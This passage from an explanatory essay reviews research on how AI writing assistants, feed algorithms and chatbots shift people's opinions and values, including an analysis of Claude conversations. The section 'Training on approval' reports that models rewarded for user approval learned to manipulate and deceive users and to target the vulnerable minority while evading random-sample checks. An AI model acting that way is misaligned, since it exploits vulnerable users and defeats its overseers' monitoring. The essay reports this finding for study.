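The researchers surveyed participants right after they wrote, so these results don't show whether the new attitudes lasted even a day. They also deliberately made the assistants one-sided. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people compose with such an assistant, treats it as an "analytic extreme" that makes the process easier to see. An ordinary assistant still has to suggest some examples and arguments rather than others, but it may well have a weaker effect and may push different writers in different directions.

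### Reordering the feed

Social media companies choose what people see over months or years, which is closer to Lena's situation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final sample was 4,965 people. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). They were, for example, 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president.

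Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Switching it on or off did not detectably change which party people identified with, or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election, also found no political effects from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one.

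Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's effects persist after people stop using it. It led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left the algorithmic feed. These people have changed what they ask to see, so turning the algorithm off doesn't restore their old feeds. If this is right, an experiment that only switches algorithms off may show no effect because the change has already happened.

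Part of the asymmetry could instead come from differences between the users themselves. The researchers randomly assigned the feed that people used during the experiment, but not the one they had used before. Only about a quarter had been using the chronological feed, which is not the default on X. People who deliberately avoid the algorithm may react to it differently from everyone else.

Other researchers changed the ranking themselves. One team used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and hostility to political opponents up or down in people's feeds. According to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), moving these posts up increased affective polarisation and moving them down reduced it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a larger field experiment in 2024 that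 tested five new ranking algorithms, most of them meant to reduce polarisation, on 9,386 users. The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three: polarisation, good experiences on the platform and time spent active there. They found no significant effect on mental health, political knowledge or support for partisan violence.

Affective polarisation is closer to a basic desire than policy opinions are. A woman who comes to detest the other party may want its supporters to fail, and not because she expects to benefit. But she would give them the same low rating if she disliked them because she believed they were dangerous, and in that case better information might change her mind.

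### What people say matters to them

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closest to measuring basic desires. They asked 200 adults in the United States to advise strangers on three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner likes the current city. After each dilemma, participants completed a values questionnaire by rating how much various descriptions of a person were like them. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed not to recommend anything or promote any values. The other 50 read a fixed text that AI systems had written.

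After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than the readers did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 6, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. They mainly rated achievement and status more highly, and reported nearly as much concern for other people as before. The difference had disappeared by the end of the next dilemma, which took about six minutes. The researchers had not told people that the study was about changes in values. How much someone liked a chatbot did not predict how much their answers changed.

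The chatbots may not have caused all of this. People who talked to one spent nearly four minutes longer on the dilemma than those who read the text, and the extra thinking could have changed their answers by itself. It is also doubtful that anyone's preferences changed, because a preference doesn't normally vanish within minutes. The conversation probably made people more aware of some things they already wanted. That could still matter a great deal to someone who accepts the job before the effect wears off.

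Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Teng and others on moral judgments. Five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's judgments changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. People found the two kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. An effect that lasts two weeks suggests a real change of mind, but someone can judge an action differently because she sees the facts differently, and still care about the same things.

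### Handing over judgments of value

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during a week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of them. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was examining its own product, but the researchers published their instructions so that others could repeat the analysis elsewhere.

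The researchers call a value judgment distorted if it is not authentic to the person's own values. For example, someone may see that a forest matters, but a chatbot pressures her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person really values, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion, which arises when a user hands moral judgments over to the chatbot. They rated this potential as moderate when a user regularly asks the chatbot whether she is a good person, and severe when she trusts only its ethical guidance.

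Between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations showed severe potential for distorted value judgments. The researchers also looked for potential for distorted beliefs and for actions that went against people's values. They found moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those about software.

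In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that users' beliefs had actually become distorted, and in 0.018 per cent they found signs of distorted actions. Some users had sent romantic messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They detected no value judgments that had actually become distorted.

This last result is hard to interpret, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Their method depends largely on users expressing regret or resentment in the same conversation, and many people would never go back to complain to a chatbot. A more serious problem is that the method can detect people who acted against their values, but not people whose values a chatbot replaced. If Claude had changed what a user valued, she would have nothing to regret, and her new judgments would be authentic to her new values. For the same reason, the method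 would not flag Mele's Beth the morning after she was brainwashed.

### Training on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by rewarding them for the approval of simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

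These users were simulated, so the experiment shows what training can teach a model, not how real people would change. Some evidence suggests that real people's approval would reward similar behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They also did so for conversations in which users had actually adopted distorted beliefs. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments got a thumbs-up much less often, probably because regret was one of the signs.

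Companies often train a preference model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. They don't usually train directly on a raw count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model on 360 prompts written to elicit responses in which Claude takes over a user's judgment. Choosing the answers that the preference model rated highest made such responses neither much more nor much less common.

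### Would these changes be people's own?

Joan's new attitude to disarmament is more likely to be her own if the chatbot changed her mind by giving her reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders changed people's minds more when they made more checkable claims. This suggests that people were responding to the arguments, unlike Viktor with his jingle. But false claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. Some people may have taken the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without assessing any of them. Joan may then be like Mele's King George, who reasons sensibly from false reports. She has used her judgment, but whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions has had a good deal of control over what she concluded.

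The biased writing assistants' influence looks covert in Colburn's sense because so few people noticed it. But warnings made no difference, which suggests that the influence can survive disclosure. The warnings may have been too general to settle this, because they told people that an assistant might be biased without telling them that its suggestions were why they now opposed the death penalty, for example. To apply Colburn's test, researchers would have to show each writer how their answers had changed and which suggestions they had seen, and then ask them again. If the writer returned to their earlier view, the influence was covert.

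The effect may have declined from 12.9 points to 1.9 because people forgot the conversation without ever reviewing their opinions. The decline therefore doesn't show that people can undo the influence. For Arneson, what matters is whether a person would think again if she had reason to. Researchers could test this by giving Joan the best case against disarmament a month later and seeing whether she takes it seriously. Encouragingly, 48 per cent of people who began by opposing a position supported it after talking to an AI system, so many of them were able to change their minds at least once. The users who regretted sending Claude's messages also reconsidered, without anyone asking them to. A user of X can unfollow an activist with one click, though the activist's posts may make her less likely to want to.

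All these tests concern the origin of a change, but we hardly know whether people's basic desires have changed at all. To find out, researchers would have to ask different questions, such as whether Lena would still want the clips if nobody she knew watched them and they taught her nothing. They could also offer her a free choice between the clips and a documentary. They would need to compare app users with similar people who don't have the app, because tastes change anyway.

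The study would also have to last much longer. The ten-month follow-up measured the lasting effect on people's attitudes of conversations that typically took 14 minutes, whereas Lena uses her app every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain their effects or add to them. If the effects add up, experiments on single conversations will greatly underestimate how much an app can change its users' tastes. If people get used to the influence and discount it, the same experiments may overestimate the change.
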